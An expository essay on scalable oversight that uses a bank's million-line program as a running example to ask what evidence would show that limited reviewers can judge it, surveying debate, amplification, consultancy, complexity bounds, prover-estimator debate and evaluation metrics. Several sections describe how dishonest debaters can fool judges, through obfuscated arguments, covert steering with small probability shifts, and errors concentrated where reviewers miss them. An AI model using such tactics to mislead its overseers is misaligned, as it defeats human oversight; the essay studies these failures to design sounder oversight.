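# What would show that limited overseers can reliably judge objects too large or opaque to inspect

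## The claim that a demonstration has to support

Indirect oversight means judging or steering something without inspecting all of it, by looking at small pieces, reading summaries, hearing arguments or using tools, as an auditor does when sampling invoices. In AI safety it is mostly studied as scalable oversight, which asks how people, or weaker AI models standing in for them, can supervise AI systems whose work they could not do or even read in full. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets a strict standard, requiring a method of oversight to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. Researchers have proposed several methods but have little evidence that any of them meets this standard on large objects. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate, one of the main proposals, as primarily theoretical, with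 little testing at scale.

Suppose an AI has written a million-line program to handle a bank's payments, and a reviewer has one hour to accept or reject it. At one line per second, which is far too fast to understand the code, she would read 3,600 lines, or 0.36% of the program. Here the program is the object, the reviewer is the overseer (the person or model whose verdict counts), and her hour is the oversight budget. The bank wants to know whether any way of using that hour gives a verdict it can rely on, and what evidence should convince it.

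### Large objects and opaque ones

The reviewer's problem is that the program is too large. She can read any single page, and about 280 colleagues skimming at her speed would cover the whole program in the same hour, but none of them would then know how the parts fit together. Other objects are opaque, meaning that their full contents are available but not in a form people understand. The numbers that make up a neural network are the standard example, and an AI's plan could be another. *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, a blog post from 2026, points out that people might be unable to inspect even one plan if the AI frames it in terms of its own inscrutable model of the world.

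When an object is large but readable, someone with enough time can work out the right verdict afterwards. Extra time with an opaque object may not bring any understanding, so an experimenter needs another way to know the answer. Observing the object's behaviour is an obvious alternative, but it is risky because behaviour on the cases tried may not carry over to the rest. In the approach to neural networks that ARC (the Alignment Research Center) pursues, a correlation between two neurons across 100 samples is never enough to conclude that they are correlated in general.

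Evidence that the reviewer judges programs well also doesn't show that she can change them well. She can reject the program for one sound reason, but to approve a new version of the part that computes interest, she needs to know what else depends on that part, and any mistake she makes goes into the program itself. She could be very good at spotting bad programs and still approve a repair that breaks something 600,000 lines away.

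### Christiano's proposal for objects that nobody can read

Paul Christiano worked on the case of opaque objects. An AI that runs for a long time has to choose what to remember and in what form. If a person must approve those choices, the AI might have to keep all its notes in plain language, and it would then fall behind systems that use denser codes. In *Learning representations*, Christiano treated this as a good challenge problem for testing whether his approach was feasible, and he sketched a solution in a follow-up post.

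It begins with an encoder, E, that turns a single picture x into a compact code, and a decoder, D, that turns the code back into a picture, x′ = D(E(x)). The overseer cannot read the code, so she compares x with x′ and rates the reconstruction. Her ratings train the encoder and decoder together, under a limit on the length of the code. Training can then discard details she does not expect to need.

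Overseeing changes to a code is slightly more complicated. Suppose the AI should turn a winter scene into a summer one by applying a learned operation f to codes alone, and the overseer knows how to make the same change, F, to an ordinary picture. To produce a training example, the system decodes a code z, applies F to the picture and encodes the result, which gives E(F(D(z))). To grade the AI's work, the system decodes the codes from before and after the change, and the overseer rates the pair D(z) and D(f(z)). Christiano concluded that she loses nothing by working this way. That seems right only as long as the decoder stays faithful on codes unlike those in its training. In the reconstruction step she can see what went missing by comparing the result with the original picture, but the altered code f(z) has no original, so she knows only as much about it as the decoder shows her.

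For objects larger than pictures, Christiano used what he called messages. They are built from a set S of simple pieces, such as scraps of English that a person can read and understand in five seconds. A message is one piece plus a list of other messages it can refer to. Its size is one plus the sizes of all the messages on its list, and he capped it at 1,000. An overseer with copies of the current AI as assistants can work through a message piece by piece. With their help, she trains a new encoder that compresses a whole message into one symbol of a denser language, S⁺, and a decoder that unpacks it, while a stronger AI learns to work in S⁺ directly. She then repeats the step with the stronger AI as her assistant. One symbol of the next language, S⁺⁺, unpacks into up to 1,000 symbols of S⁺, each of which unpacks into up to 1,000 scraps of English, so a single S⁺⁺ symbol can represent up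 to 1,000,000 scraps.

At five seconds a scrap, a person would need almost 1,400 hours to read what that one symbol stands for. The bank's reviewer could read 720 scraps in her hour, fewer than a single full-sized symbol of S⁺ stands for. So the overseer relies on assistants from the start, and by the second level they are working in a language she cannot read. A mistake in the lower language could pass into the higher one without her ever seeing it in English.

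Christiano called it completely unclear whether the proposal was realistic, and said that he had not addressed any of the practical difficulties. He concluded that overseeing unreadable representations faces no barrier in principle. *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* keeps some of his ideas about what an overseen AI should be like but rejects his training algorithms, arguing that none of them would work very well. More argument on paper is unlikely to settle whether the proposal would work in practice, so somebody has to build such a system, or a part of one, and count its errors.

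### The methods on offer

The simplest method is to split the task into parts. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) have a person break a question into subquestions, give these to copies of an AI and assemble the answer. If the question is about a document too long to read, the person looks at small parts of it as needed. The AI then trains on the team's answers, so the next round starts with better assistants. They tested the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and the AI learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. But a hand-written algorithm split the questions, and they say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a 2021 attempt at a more realistic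 task, in which Wu and colleagues set out to summarise entire books with a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time.

Judgements about the parts are hard to combine into a reliable judgement about the whole. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that no existing method satisfactorily combines uncertain judgements whose errors tend to occur together. If the reviewer sends 20,000 pieces of the program to 20,000 copies of one model, the copies will miss the same kinds of errors, so their approvals are much weaker evidence than 20,000 independent approvals would be.

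With critique, a model searches the object for flaws and the overseer checks what it reports. For example, the model might report that line 412,006 of a program skips a password check, and the overseer might read the forty lines around it and agree. This works when a reported flaw is easy to confirm. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start from cases where the flaw is too hard for a person to judge or the report is itself flawed. The overseer then needs a critique of the critique, and so on.

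That regress leads to debate, in which two models compete by taking turns to make short statements, usually for opposing answers. A judge (the overseer in this role) picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In some versions, one model proposes an answer and the other only criticises it. The debaters may show the judge small parts of an object too big to show whole, provided they cannot fake what they show; the bank's reviewer would want them to quote lines that she can look up. Irving and colleagues rest the whole method on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they treat its truth in any given setting as an empirical matter. If the claim holds, the judge can follow a single line of argument and ignore the huge number of others that the debaters could have had. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues,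 2026) shows that in theory the amount the judge must check can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer before the judge. In the version described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the consultant has an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer and the judge cannot see the story being discussed, so guessing would score 50%. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a judge in consultancy. The bank's reviewer is in the same position if she spends her hour asking the AI to explain its own program.

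### A sentence with blanks

"Debate works" is too vague to test. Zhang and colleagues come close to the right form. They model a review as a series of checks with a fixed limit on the number of rounds, and they call the review certified if it meets two conditions: it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the model on the other side does, and it accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. With size and subject added, the claim that a demonstration has to support looks like this:

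> An overseer with *this budget*, facing *this adversary*, reaches a wrong verdict at most *this often* on *these tasks*, for objects up to *this size*.

The bank might fill it in as follows. A professional programmer has one hour and two debating models to decide whether a payments program of up to a million lines lets outsiders read customer data. When facing an AI that has learned to hide such leaks, the programmer accepts at most 1 in 100 leaky programs and rejects at most 1 in 10 sound ones.

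The error rate needs two numbers, how often the reviewer accepts a bad program and how often she rejects a good one, because a reviewer who rejects everything never accepts a bad program. Suppose the million-line program consists of 20,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code) of 50 lines each, and exactly one contains a leak. At a line per second, the reviewer can skim 72 functions in an hour. If she picks them at random and always recognises the leak when she reads it, she finds it with probability 72/20,000, so she accepts the leaky program more than 99% of the time. If every tenth function had the same fault, she would miss it only about once in 2,000 reviews. Spot checks therefore work well against widespread faults but are close to useless against a single one, which is why cleverer methods are needed. More checking also makes her more likely to reject a sound program. If she wrongly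 condemns one sound function in a hundred, and one failed check means rejection, she accepts a sound program less than half the time after 72 checks.

"At most this often" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to each false claim or to an average over tasks. Zhang and colleagues bound the chance of accepting each false claim, while most experiments report an average. If 990 of 1,000 leaky programs have crude leaks that a reviewer always catches and 10 have subtle leaks that she always misses, her average error is 1%, but her error on subtle leaks is 100%. The bound on each claim is a stronger guarantee, but it takes as given how often a single check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Somebody has to establish both rates for every application. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used a second language model in place of the reviewer, so they give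 no estimate of how reliable people are.

### Four demands

The blanks fix what a demonstration must contain: known answers, a comparison with full access, adversarial cases, and growth in size.

**Known answers.** To count a method's wrong verdicts, researchers need to know the right ones from a source other than the method itself. They call these right verdicts the ground truth. Suppose the bank tries debate on 200 real programs, and its reviewers finish confident, mostly agree with one another and accept 190. If 30 of those 190 leak data in a way that no reviewer noticed, the results look the same as if none did. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* says that hard real-world tasks come without ground truth and that people cannot evaluate them. The speaker proposes that experimenters alter answers on purpose, so that they know what is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks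 that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert cannot, or finished research problems whose results the model has not seen.

The surprising part of the claim is that an hour is enough. Suppose reviewers with an hour and a debate catch 80 of 100 planted leaks. If reviewers with an hour and no debate catch 79, the debate added next to nothing. If an overseer with full access, who has the whole program and months to read it, also catches about 80, the short review lost very little. If she catches all 100, it lost a fifth of the leaks. The figure of 80 alone can't distinguish these cases. The full-access overseer can also find faults that nobody planted. Without her, the experimenters would mark a reviewer wrong for rejecting a supposedly sound program that does leak. This comparison is much harder to arrange for opaque objects, because having full access to one doesn't mean understanding it.

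**Adversarial cases.** Suppose experimenters plant leaks from a list of common programming mistakes and reviewers catch 95 in 100. The five they miss may share a feature, perhaps that each depends on two distant functions that look harmless separately. An AI trained on the reviewers' approval would be rewarded only for leaks of that type, and it could come to produce little else. The miss rate would then climb from 5% towards 100% without the reviewers getting any worse. Bowkis and colleagues expect this even from AI systems that are not plotting anything, since training for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. An adversary also need not lie. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it, even when she reaches the right verdict on the question at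 issue.

Experimenters will want to start with small programs because they can check them. Suppose the error rate is 2% at 1,000 lines and 3% at 10,000. If it rises by one point with each tenfold increase in length, it reaches 5% at a million lines, which the bank may accept. If it rises in proportion to the added lines, it reaches 50%, no better than a coin flip, at about 430,000 lines. Two measurements can't distinguish these cases. Small programs also can't contain every kind of fault. A leak that depends on two functions 600,000 lines apart can't exist in a program of 10,000 lines. Oversight may also become less reliable as the AI grows stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

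Even a good series of measurements only covers programs up to some size, and the bank's next program will probably be larger than any in the tests. *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* asks experimenters who claim that a result will generalise to explain how the method makes up for the overseer's particular weaknesses, and to argue that the same mechanism will work in the real task. In the reviewer's case, they would have to explain why a debate would bring the two distant functions to her attention, and why it would still do so when the functions are hidden among a million lines.

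## What mathematical proofs show about checking large objects

Unlike a series of measurements, a theorem can cover programs of every size. The simplest such theorem for debate is in *Debate is efficient with your time*, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate how little a judge has to read when two debaters do the rest of the work.

### Twenty-three bits from a million steps

The debaters argue over whether a function f returns 0 or 1 on an n-bit input that both can see. They write messages in turn, one arguing for 0 and the other for 1. The judge then reads bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each based on the bits she has already read. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that always lets her reach the right verdict when the debater on the correct side plays well, whatever the other debater does. Only the bits she reads count, so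 the transcript can be extremely long.

The main tool is cross-examination. Take a computation of s steps, each of which combines two bits into a new one, like the gates of an electronic circuit. Alice claims that the result is 0 and writes down the outcome of every step. Bob claims that it is 1 and names a single step. He can name one whose outcome doesn't follow from the two bits that went into it, or he can name the last step if Alice's own record ends in 1. The judge reads the number of the step, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then three more bits: the recorded outcome and the two bits behind it. She rules for Bob if his complaint holds up and for Alice if it doesn't. Hence

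> DQC(f) ≤ log₂(s) + 3

If the true result is 0, Alice can write a correct record, and Bob has no error to name. If the true result is 1 and Alice's record ends in 0, the record must differ from the true computation at some step. At the first such step, the two input bits are correct but the output is wrong, so Bob can name that step.

The judge therefore needs 20 + 3 = 23 bits to check a computation of 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, and 43 bits to check one of 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 trillion. Each doubling of the number of steps adds one bit. Bob shows the judge where to look, so she doesn't have to rely on luck as the bank's reviewer did when picking functions at random.

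No protocol can do much better on most questions of interest. A judge who reads ℓ bits one after another could look in fewer than 2^ℓ different places, across all possible values of those bits. If she could never look at some input bit, the same arguments would win whatever its value, so her verdict couldn't depend on it. To compute a function that depends on all n input bits, she must therefore read at least log₂(n) bits. For example, whether a string of 2²⁰ bits contains an odd number of ones depends on every bit, so the judge must read at least 20 bits. With cross-examination, reading 23 is enough. Letting her make random choices and be wrong a third of the time lowers the minimum by at most three bits.

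The paper's central theorem is that a judge who reads O(log n) bits, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log n, can decide exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, however long it runs. The suffix "/poly" allows one prepared hint for each input length. Irving and colleagues had already shown that debate before a judge with a reasonable amount of time can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply cross-examination to that judge's computation. Alice writes it out, Bob names an error in it, and a second judge checks one step. To prove the converse, they use the fact that a judge who reads c·log₂(n) bits has only about n^c places to look, so they can shorten the debate to that length and write down the judge's whole behaviour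 as a table.

The fixed multiple affects the guaranteed limit on queries. The paper's conclusion gives around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however hard the problem is. But a task that takes n³ steps takes about 2⁶⁰ steps on such an input, and cross-examination then guarantees only that 63 queries are enough, which is still very little reading.

### What the bound takes for granted

The proof makes four assumptions that a bank couldn't rely on. One is that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the one defending the correct answer always finds the winning move. Another is that somebody writes out the whole computation. For 2⁴⁰ steps at one bit each, Alice's record fills about 137 gigabytes, and Bob has to search it for the error, which the judge can then check quickly.

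Each step must also be right or wrong by a rule everyone knows. Combining two bits meets this condition, but deciding whether a function "handles customer data appropriately" does not. Finally, the judge must never err on the step she checks, since a dishonest Bob would choose the step she is most likely to misjudge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list weaker debaters and human value judgements among their open problems, and ask whether debates between actual language models would show the logarithmic scaling. Other papers have weakened some of the assumptions, usually by adding a new one.

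### Debaters with limited time

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. If a task takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited power. The paper models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The number of questions that real people must answer stays constant as T grows.

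They also replace steps that are either right or wrong with steps on which people disagree. Their example is a review of the research on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her figure. Small errors in thousands of such figures could add up, so the theorem requires that if every judgement's probability shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount.

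The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with the length of the task, though it can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires the judge to detect an error of 1 in 600 in Alice's figure, and its formula calls for about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a true claim wins at least three times in five and a false one at most twice in five, so the bank would have to repeat the debate to be confident. The constants can surely be improved, and a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different ones, but budgeting for human reviewers from a theorem of this kind requires working them out first.

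The debaters still have to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debaters can avoid writing out a whole argument by expanding it only where they disagree. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one he thinks is false, Alice splits that one, and they continue until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge. If every claim splits into ten, through six levels of splitting, the full argument has a million pieces at the bottom, but the debate reaches only one of them.

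In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happened when people debated physics questions in roughly this way. They fixed several problems. For example, dishonest debaters made vague statements and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. An early form of cross-examination fixed this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement. The copy doesn't know what was said later in the debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

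They had no fix for obfuscated arguments, their term for arguments with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate, although both know the conclusion is false. The standard illustration uses a number N that is the product of two secret primes of about 1,000 bits each. Quick tests show that N is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong, but to say which range contains one he would have to factor N, and no known method does that in a reasonable time. If he guesses at each of the thousand or so halvings that follow, he reaches a factor about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ debates.

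Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard. The physics debates worried them more. They could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, and they saw no obvious way to tell these arguments from honest ones. To build one, they pick a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then assume it and repeat. After enough rounds, the dishonest debater has a set of false but plausible assumptions to argue from. Honest arguments were also long, with around 30 claims in trees that were less than half expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side on it.

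Obfuscation does not give the judge more to read, but Bob no longer knows where to point. In the bank's case, he could read all 20,000 functions and find a leak that sits in one of them. A leak that arises from two functions together gives him about 200 million pairs to consider, and leaks that need longer chains of functions would soon give him too many combinations to check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if there were one. Such an argument is either small or so robust that it can fail only if many of its parts are wrong.

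### Asking for probabilities instead

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks the subclaim on which the debate continues and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns points in proportion to his error, but only if she has the direction right. The protocol measures his error by comparing his probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its subclaims imply, until the last round, when human judgement decides.

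If Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten and neither of them knows which it is, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again one level down, he can be off by as little as 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

The theorem keeps Bob's effort within a fixed factor of Alice's, but that factor contains the term q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. The term is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten, so in practice the guarantee is useful only for arguments that branch very little.

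A new condition, stability, replaces Bob's pointer. An argument has stability parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies (one sixth of all studies) would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ = 4. If the conclusion instead requires all q subclaims to be true, one error overturns it, so ρ = q.

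When an honest Alice can find no stable argument, she loses, so the protocol errs toward rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. But it could reject many sound programs. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example, because every step matters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those parts of an argument to formal proof checkers. Their guarantee also holds only on average over questions drawn from some collection, not for each question.

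An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result false. Three researchers, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the mistake. A published proof can be wrong, so a bank would want a computer to check one before relying on it.

### The price of a sensitive argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the average guarantee with one that holds for every question. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her answers, Bob can show this, and she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

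Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers is false. If she says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim when the majority do not, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Checking a random paper from her two thirds therefore exposes a lie with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single false answer could be enough to create that majority, and Bob's chance of catching it falls to 1 in 50. He has the option to reject sensitive arguments because of cases like this.

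Over d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4, five levels and 99 subclaims at each split, he catches it in a single debate with probability at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 debates are enough to catch it with 99% probability. Checking everything would mean judging 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, subclaims. If the conclusion needed all 99 subclaims at every level, ρ would be 99, and Bob's random picks would be no better than checking every subclaim.

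Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument, as long as human judgement remains a black box and the questions at the bottom are all different. Bob and the judge must together consult human judgement, or Bob's prediction of it, at least 1,003 times to be right 99% of the time in this example. This is consistent with the 23 bits because the count includes Bob's own searching. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the judge's share to one question here, but Bob would have to work through the 9.5 billion pieces himself.

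The bank's claim that "no function leaks data" has a sensitivity of 20,000, because one leaking function makes it false. The protocols that cope with obfuscation save least on claims like this, which hold only if every part of the program is safe. The bank would do better with a claim that rests on many overlapping pieces of evidence, such as tests that would each reveal the same leak, if it can find such a claim that still answers its question.

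### Without an honest opponent

Every protocol so far requires one of the two debaters to argue for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes that requirement and lets the judge question a single model that may be dishonest. Instead, it requires the task to be robust, meaning that the result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human judgements behind it are wrong. The paper treats separately the case where the oracle has a simple algebraic form. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because earlier work showed that no protocol of this kind can handle every computation that consults an oracle.

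Spot checks depend on robustness, meaning that a wrong result requires a sizeable share of the judgements to be false. If that share is more than 1%, 300 random checks of a wrong result will find a false judgement about 95% of the time, whether the task involves ten thousand judgements or ten billion. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, since people make mistakes anyway, and suggest creating it by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. That would not help the bank, because if it asks k people about each of 20,000 functions, a leak can stay hidden when only about k/2 of the 20,000k answers are wrong. This is 1 in 40,000, however large k is.

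A judge can also make checking more efficient by rewinding the model, which isn't possible with a human witness. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the judge saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different one. The model answers each question without access to the others, so it can't tailor its answers to them. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the judge doesn't rewind.

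Guan and colleagues also built the protocol and measured how many questions the verifier asked and how long it ran, which is rare in this literature. On tasks that would take between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) oracle questions to evaluate directly, the verifier asked a median of about 76. The number depended on the task's robustness and hardly at all on its size, which is good evidence that the protocol scales as the theorem predicts. The verifier was faster than direct evaluation only on tasks with more than about seven million questions, and on the largest tasks it took an eighth of the time. But the oracle was a small program that recognises handwritten digits from six pixels, and the researchers built the tasks to be robust, so the bank can learn nothing from the experiment about human reviewers or about how robust real tasks are.

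All these protocols treat human answers as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead derive bounds that allow for a reviewer's mistakes. In one of their examples, about multiplying two matrices, five small randomised checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while doing the multiplication directly with the same total effort does not. They assumed the figures for how much effort each kind of check takes.

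### Right verdicts from a steered judge

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* supports its warning about the framing of truthful evidence by analyzing doubly-efficient debate. A debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe could choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which the judge never asked about. In the mathematical version, a debater called Alice shifts each of her stated probabilities up or down by a small amount Δ, depending on the message she wants to send. If Δ is small enough, her chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point, because the protocol has to tolerate honest errors of that size. The total information she conveys still grows roughly in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds.

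The paper's remedy is to let Bob challenge a persistent drift as well as a single bad figure. Averaging over W rounds makes the test more sensitive by a factor of √W. Catching the largest shift that the original protocol provably tolerates would take a window of about 256 rounds, all of which the judge would have to check. For the bank, a low error rate on "does it leak?" would therefore not rule out a debater who uses the same transcript to push the reviewer towards some other decision.

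### From a theorem to a test

An experimenter can use a proof to predict how much judges must read as computations grow, then compare that prediction with her results. If cross-examination works as the theorem describes, judges of computations with 2¹⁰, 2²⁰ and 2³⁰ steps should need to read 13, 23 and 33 bits. If the amount triples at each stage instead, one of the proof's assumptions has failed, which narrows the search for the cause. The experimenter can plant an error and count how often Bob finds it. She can also flip some of the subclaims and check whether the conclusion still holds, which gives a rough estimate of ρ for arguments about real programs. None of the papers discussed here reports such an estimate, and without one the bank can't tell whether the theorems about stable arguments apply to its program.

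A proof cannot establish that its assumptions hold for a particular reviewer, model and program. Somebody also has to turn "does this program leak customer data?" into a question with defined steps before the theorems apply. If that question leaves out a way data can escape, every debate could reach the correct answer to it and the program could still leak.

The proofs also establish that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it. In the analysis of prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's strategy with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step needs true answers that would take exponential computing time to obtain. They show that a strategy of modest size exists and leave the search for it to training. Similarly, at least one side in chess has a strategy that never loses, but knowing this doesn't help anybody play.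 *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues for this reason that learning should be at the centre of research on scalable oversight. Until a theory of learnability exists, the bank can find out whether trained debaters play the strategies in the proofs only by training some and testing them on programs whose flaws it already knows.

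## Experiments in which the right answer is known

To test debaters on programs with known flaws, the bank first needs a list of correct verdicts it can trust. The list must be independent of the method being tested, hidden from the reviewer, and contain very few errors. The reviewer must also fail fairly often when she works alone, because otherwise no method has room to improve her results.

### A usable answer key

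Programming contests keep the answers hidden and independent with little effort. Each problem comes with tests that run the submitted program on inputs its author has not seen and compare its output with the correct output. The result depends on what the program does, so arguments about the program cannot change it.

Errors in the answer key are harder to avoid. BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 Python tasks, also marks programs by running tests. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that language models reviewed every task and flagged 57%, mostly for ambiguous instructions or faulty tests. One task requires a series of values over a range of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten values, but the test accepts only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge was marked wrong for accepting them.

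Mistakes like this can make a good debate look like a bad one. In an earlier experiment on the unrepaired tasks, judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer, and the researchers traced the difference to the faulty tasks. The bank can tolerate even fewer such errors, because it wants reviewers to accept at most 1 in 100 leaky programs. If 3 in 100 of the programs labelled leaky are sound, a perfect reviewer would accept those 3 and fail the test.

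The researchers then repaired 768 of the tasks, using debate transcripts to find the faults and checking every new test against a known correct solution. This could compromise the key's independence, because debates expose the errors that debaters happen to argue about, and a key repaired this way may come to favour debate. Their main experiments used other tasks. If the bank corrects its own list, people who have not read the debates should decide the disputed cases.

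An answer key can also be accurate but not address the point in dispute. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary of their own work, describes trial debates about mathematics problems marked only on the final answer. Models often reached the right number through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems from the last few months. A critic who exposes such a step is right about the argument, but the key counts the solution as correct. The researchers dropped these problems from the main experiments.

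### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose the bank tests its reviewers on 1,000 programs, of which 900 are sound and 100 leak. A reviewer who accepts everything is right 90% of the time and catches no leaks. A reviewer who catches 80 leaks and wrongly rejects 90 sound programs is far more useful, but her accuracy is only 89%.

Macro-F1 avoids this by scoring the two verdicts separately. For the verdict "leaky", precision is the share of rejected programs that really leak, and recall is the share of leaky programs that she rejects. F1 combines the two:

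> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The verdict "sound" has its own F1, calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two. The reviewer who accepts everything has an F1 of 0.95 on sound programs and 0 on leaky ones, so her macro-F1 is about 0.47. The more useful reviewer has 0.94 and 0.59, which average to 0.76.

Another measure, the Matthews correlation, treats the verdicts and the truth as two lists and asks how closely they agree. If a reviewer catches *a* leaks, misses *b*, wrongly rejects *c* sound programs and rightly accepts *d*, it is

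> (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one who is always wrong scores −1. The formula is undefined for someone who accepts everything, and by convention she gets 0. Its advantage is that anyone who guesses scores about 0, however often she accepts. The macro-F1 of a guesser depends on her habits:

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
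| Accepts everything | 90% | 0.47 | 0 |
| Accepts nine in ten at random | 82% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Catches 80 leaks, wrongly rejects 90 sound programs | 89% | 0.76 | 0.56 |

The bank would still want to see the two error rates themselves, since quite different mixtures of errors can produce the same score.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to evaluating oversight by the judge's accuracy. They imagine a protocol in which an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. The judge would therefore be more than 90% accurate without any oversight, but would also believe a dishonest model.

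Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, with the AI defending the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other:

> agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the AI defend it, and p(false) is the probability that she gives the false answer after hearing the AI defend that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. In the protocol where the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0.

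A small trial on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, used a version of the score with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge working alone scored 1.24, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single advocate, left this judge easier to mislead than working alone, so a result showing only that debate beats consultancy is weak evidence that debate helps. The score also depends on the assumption that a model lies as well when instructed to as it would for its own reasons. Because the score is an average, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too, as one piece of vulnerable code could cause a disaster.

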